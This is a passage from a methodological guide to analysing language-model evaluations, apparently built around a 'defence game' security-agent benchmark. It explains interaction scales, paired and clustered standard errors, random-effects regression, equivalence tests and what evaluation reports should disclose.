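The sign flips even though the scores are the same, because log-odds give more weight to a point gained near 100% than to one gained in the middle of the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials of two treatments at once, defines the interaction in three ways: as a difference, a ratio of rates and a ratio of odds. The table adds a fourth, which removes the guessing floor by replacing each score $p$ with $(p-0.2)/0.8$ before computing the log-odds.

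| Scale | Effect of the rules, familiar names | Effect of the rules, nonsense names | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +37 | +45 | −8 |
| Ratio of scores | × 1.67 | × 2.80 | × 0.60 |
| Log-odds | +2.24 | +1.95 | +0.30 |
| Log-odds without the guessing floor | +2.45 | +3.22 | −0.77 |

A ratio below 1 corresponds to a negative interaction. The last row is very sensitive to the 0.25 because that score is so close to chance, but it shows that even choosing log-odds doesn't determine the sign of the interaction.

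Geoff Loftus showed in 1978 that stretching or squeezing the scale can remove an interaction unless the lines cross, but Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of this problem. In the defence game the lines don't cross, because the rules help with both kinds of names, and familiar names help with and without the rules. If the rules had raised the score with familiar names and lowered it with nonsense names, no change of scale that keeps the scores in order could have removed the interaction, and the evaluator could safely report one.

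Finding no interaction on one scale isn't very informative either. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both.

The right scale depends on the decision. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The programme prevents more resignations on site, but its effect in log-odds is larger for remote staff. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible now should mentor the staff on site. If it expects the high resignation rate there to end, the log-odds may be the better guide to where mentoring will work later.

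Someone deciding whether to write rules for a security agent should use percentage points, because each point corresponds to a number of infections stopped. A claim about how the model combines its knowledge with the rules requires a theory of how ability turns into right answers, and nobody has a well-tested theory of this for language models.

The interaction in this example is also too uncertain to interpret. If the errors in the four scores were independent, the interaction's standard error would be 4.2 points, or 0.26 in log-odds. Both 95% intervals include zero (−16 to 0 points and −0.22 to 0.81 in log-odds). An interaction combines the noise of four scores, and detecting an 8-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 880 independent scenarios.

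### Why no single percentage is due to knowledge

Readers of an evaluation often ask what share of the score came from stored knowledge. The four scores support several answers:

| Calculation | Share |
|---|---|
| No-rules score divided by full score, 0.55 / 0.92 | 60% |
| Knowledge advantage divided by full score, 0.22 / 0.92 | 24% |
| Share of the gain over the floor, adding familiar names first, 0.30 / 0.67 | 45% |
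| Share of the gain over the floor, adding familiar names last, 0.22 / 0.67 | 33% |
| The last two in log-odds | 37% and 45% |

The first calculation counts every answer the model can give without rules as knowledge, including lucky guesses. The third and fourth divide the same 0.67, the gap between the lowest and highest cells, and differ only in whether the familiar names are added before or after the rules. In log-odds, the order has the opposite effect. Averaging the two orders gives 39% in points and 41% in log-odds, but this only splits the interaction equally between two sources that produced it together.

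Familiar names raised the score by 22 points when the rules were in the prompt and by 30 points when they weren't. Stating the result this way doesn't require any of these choices.

### The error on a paired difference

Each scenario appears under both kinds of names, so the evaluator can compare results scenario by scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this *paired* analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, and it works just as well for one model under two conditions.

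With the rules given, the 400 scenarios divide as follows:

| | Right with nonsense names | Wrong with nonsense names |
|---|---|---|
| Right with familiar names | 264 | 104 |
| Wrong with familiar names | 16 | 16 |

Let $d_i$ be the familiar score minus the nonsense score on scenario $i$. It is +1 in 104 scenarios, −1 in 16 and 0 in the other 280, so the average is

$$\bar d=\frac{104-16}{400}=0.22$$

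The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Only the 120 scenarios where the results differ have a square other than zero:

$$s^2=\frac{104+16}{400}-0.22^2=0.2516,\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.2516}{400}}\approx0.025$$

The 95% interval is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.17 to 0.27. Miller divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when computing the variance, which makes no visible difference here.

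Treating the two runs as unrelated gives 0.027, so pairing reduced the error very little. Pairing helps when the same scenarios are hard in both conditions, and here the two sets of results have a correlation of only 0.13. Miller's invented examples have correlations between 0.37 and 0.64, so pairing reduces the error much more there.

The 16 scenarios that the model solved only with nonsense names are worth reading. Familiar names may have misled the model, or its answers may simply vary from run to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) reports that two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, even though 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out to give a knowledge advantage near zero, so the evaluator should always report both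 counts.

### When scenarios share their rules

The calculation above treats the 400 scenarios as independent, but they might come from 20 rule sets with 20 scenarios each. If familiar names help a lot under one rule set and hardly at all under another, scenarios from the same set tend to have similar differences, so the 400 scenarios contain less information than 400 independent ones would.

Miller's formula for the paired and *clustered* standard error is

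$$SE=\frac1n\Big(\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{ic}-\bar d)(d_{jc}-\bar d)\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $c$ runs over the rule sets and $i$ and $j$ over the scenarios in each. With $m$ scenarios in a set, the terms where $i=j$ add up to about $ms^2$. The other $m(m-1)$ terms average $\rho s^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between differences in the same set. Adding up all the sets gives

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

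With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.05$, the last factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the error becomes 0.0251 × √1.95 ≈ 0.035. The interval widens to about 0.15 to 0.29. Even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size to 205 independent scenarios.

In Miller's data from real models, accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

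Only some kinds of similarity affect the error in the knowledge advantage. A rule set that is hard under both kinds of names doesn't widen the error, because its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The correlation in the formula is between differences, so the evaluator should estimate it from differences rather than scores.

Whether to include this extra error depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's February 2026 summary of one of its publications, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. An evaluator interested only in these 20 rule sets needs to account for variation between runs, while one who wants to say how the model would handle a new rule set needs the clustered error.

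### Splitting the gap with a glossary

To find out how much of the 0.22 comes from the strangeness of the names, the evaluator adds the glossary control, with the rules given, and the model scores 0.88:

$$0.92-0.70=(0.92-0.88)+(0.88-0.70)=0.04+0.18$$

Telling the model what the nonsense names stand for recovers 18 of the 22 points. The other 4 are presumably lost because the names are awkward to read and write.

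The split assumes that the glossary lets the model use everything it knows about the familiar names and has no other effect. If the model made only partial use of the glossary, the 0.18 would be too low. The figure could also be too high, because a model that translates *brell* into "isolate" at the start no longer has to keep five meaningless words apart. That could make the rules easier to follow even if the model knew nothing about security.

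The 0.04 is also quite uncertain. If the model got 28 scenarios right only with familiar names and 12 right only with the glossary, the paired standard error would be 0.016, or 0.022 with the same clustering as before. Using 0.022, the 95% interval would run from just below zero to 0.08. The awkward names may not have lowered accuracy at all, or they may account for over a third of the gap.

### Logistic regression with random effects

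With more conditions, unequal rule sets and several runs per scenario, subtracting by hand becomes tedious. A *logistic regression* estimates all the effects at once from the individual answers. If $F$ is 1 for familiar names and 0 for nonsense ones, and $R$ is 1 when the prompt contains the rules, the simplest version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_F F+\beta_R R+\beta_{FR}FR$$

For the scores above, $\beta_0$ is −1.10, $\beta_F$ is 1.30, $\beta_R$ is 1.95, and $\beta_{FR}$, the same log-odds interaction as before, is 0.30. So far, these coefficients only express the information in the table in another form.

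The regression is useful because it includes *random effects*. The evaluator adds one term for each scenario, which is positive if the scenario is easier than average and negative if it is harder. The regression assumes that these terms follow a bell curve and estimates its width. It therefore doesn't treat four answers about one scenario as if they came from four unrelated scenarios. The evaluator adds a term for each rule set in the same way.

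The regression also needs a second term for rule sets, one that lets the effect of familiar names vary between them. Without it, the regression accounts for some rule sets being harder than others but treats the effect of names as the same in all of them, which again makes the standard error too small. If the evaluator used several sets of nonsense names, the regression needs a term for those too.

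Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a random-effects model of the scores reproduces Miller's paired and clustered standard errors for two language models and extends to any number of them. An evaluator can use the same method to compare conditions instead of language models. NIST applied a logistic-type version to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simpler methods, but this version requires more assumptions.

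Coefficients from a regression with random effects are usually larger than those computed from the average scores, because they describe the effect on a given scenario instead of the change in the average. To convert them back to points, the evaluator should use the fitted regression to predict the score for every scenario under each condition, average the predictions within each condition, and subtract one average from the other. The evaluator should also check whether the conclusions hold when the logistic curve has a floor of 0.20, because an ordinary logistic curve falls toward zero, while guessing gets a fifth of the answers right.

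With only 20 rule sets, the software may not estimate all these terms reliably. The hand calculation is a good check on the regression, because a large disagreement usually means that something is wrong with the regression. People who would rather not write the code can use *evalci* (2026), a free library that computes paired and clustered comparisons directly from the output of common testing software.

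### More runs, more scenarios or more rule sets

A model may answer the same scenario differently each time, so part of the error comes from this variation and part from the choice of scenarios. Averaging several answers per scenario reduces only the error from the model's variation.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the answers to each scenario first and compute the error from those averages, because treating 2,000 answers to 400 scenarios as 2,000 independent results would make the estimated error far too small. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls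 how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across many benchmarks and found that the model's own variation is typically larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

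Repeated runs would help much less in the defence game because its scenarios share rules. Suppose half of the variance of 0.2516 comes from the model's own variation. Five answers per scenario in each condition would lower the clustered error only from 0.035 to 0.031. Adding 20 more rule sets of the same size would lower it to 0.025 and require twice the original number of answers instead of five times. No number of extra scenarios from the same 20 rule sets could lower it below 0.025, since the differences between those rule sets would remain.

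Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent scenarios needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. For familiar and nonsense names, it becomes

$$n=\Big(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big(V+\frac{W_F}{r_F}+\frac{W_N}{r_N}\Big)$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the true differences between scenarios, $W_F$ and $W_N$ are the variances of the model's answers to the same scenario with each kind of name, and $r_F$ and $r_N$ are the numbers of answers per scenario. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. If 30% of scenarios change result between conditions, as in the example, detecting a 5-point gap with one answer each takes about 930 independent scenarios. If the scenarios are grouped into rule sets of 20, with a correlation of 0.05 within each set, it takes about 1,820 scenarios, or 91 rule sets.

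### Showing that a gap is negligible

Suppose a newer model gets 24 scenarios right only with familiar names and 16 right only with nonsense names. The gap is 0.02 with a paired error of 0.016, so the 95% interval includes zero. This doesn't establish that renaming made no difference, although many reports would state that it does. A test with only ten scenarios would almost always produce an interval that includes zero, whatever the model relied on.

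An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses a margin, say 5 points in either direction. One test then checks whether the data rule out a true gap above +5 points, and the other whether they rule out one below −5. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the gap is negligible by that standard. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval (not the usual 95%) lies entirely inside the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is the standard introduction to the procedure, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) is a shorter one with a free calculator.

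For the newer model, the 90% interval is 0.02 ± 1.645 × 0.016, or about −0.01 to 0.05. Its upper end is 0.046 before rounding, so the gap passes the equivalence test. When the same scores are analyzed with the clustering described earlier, the standard error is 0.022, the interval reaches 0.056, and the gap fails. An evaluator who ignored the shared rules would have claimed an equivalence that the data don't support.

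Evaluators must choose the margin before seeing the results, based on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company might ask how many points a model could lose on the company's own oddly named tools before it would choose another model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin the data would support instead of choosing one. In the clustered example, that is 5.6 points, which readers can compare with their own margin.

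Singh gives a sample-size formula for this test. With $p_d$ as the share of scenarios whose result changes between conditions and $m$ now standing for the margin,

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh sets the two $z$ values to 1.645 and 0.84, aiming for an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero. But each of the two tests then fails 20% of the time, and both have to succeed, so the chance is only about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises it to the intended 80%. For the newer model, $p_d$ is 0.10, and a 5-point margin requires 343 independent scenarios, or about 670 if the scenarios come in sets of 20. A true gap other than zero would require more.

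### Reading the pattern

The table lists the most useful combinations of differences, since no single difference shows where a model's answers come from. For each combination, it also gives a rival explanation that the scores alone can't rule out.

| Pattern | What it supports | Remaining rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large knowledge advantage, mostly recovered with a glossary | The model uses what it knows about the familiar names | The glossary also made the task easier to follow |
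| Large knowledge advantage, hardly recovered with a glossary | Strange names are hard to process | The model didn't use the glossary |
| Negligible knowledge advantage, large rule benefit with nonsense names | The model works from the rules | It recognised the task behind the names |
| High score without rules, rule benefit near zero | Stored knowledge is enough for these items | The questions leak their answers, or the model memorised them |
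| Low score without rules, rule benefit near zero | The model gets little from the rules | The rules are unclear, or the answers have the wrong format |
| Low changed-rule score with many default errors | Prior knowledge overrides the stated rule | The model missed the rule or took it for a mistake |
| Low changed-rule score with errors spread evenly | The model has trouble applying the new rule | The changed task is harder for any solver |
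| Negative interaction in points | Knowledge and rules partly replace each other | The score is close to its ceiling |

The patterns can also occur together. In the worked example, the model fits the first row, but its score after renaming, 0.70, is still 45 points above the score without rules. The model relies on both the names and the rules, so a report that mentioned only one would be misleading.

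An evaluator who computes every difference for several models and rule changes will find some significant results by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by naming the main comparison before the run, and can still report the others as exploratory.

### What a report must disclose

Miller's article recommends reporting the number of questions and clusters, along with the standard error of every score and difference. Guidance has since become more specific. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a minimum standard for software engineering research, calls for repeated runs, confidence intervals, effect sizes and tests that fit the design. In January 2026, the US agency NIST published draft guidance on running and reporting benchmark evaluations, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March.

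None of this guidance is specific to separating knowledge from rules. For that purpose, readers need:

- The full prompt for each condition, including tool descriptions, and the program that extracts answers from replies. Singh changed only the extraction step for one model, and its reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566.
- The model version, its settings, and any limits on output or steps.
- The numbers of scenarios, rule sets, name sets and runs per scenario.
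- All four scores and the chance level, as well as the differences between them.
- The standard error of each difference, how the evaluator computed it, and how many scenarios changed in each direction.
- The scale of any interaction, and whether its sign survives on another scale.
- The main comparison and any equivalence margin, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
- Refusals, missing answers, invalid actions and runs that reached a limit, counted separately for each condition.
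- The results of the comprehension, recognition and glossary checks, including those that failed.
- The result of every run on every scenario, with the same scenario number in every condition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept 5,000 results per condition but hadn't linked them across conditions, so it couldn't run a paired test. An evaluator who keeps the rule systems private can still publish these results without the text of the scenarios.
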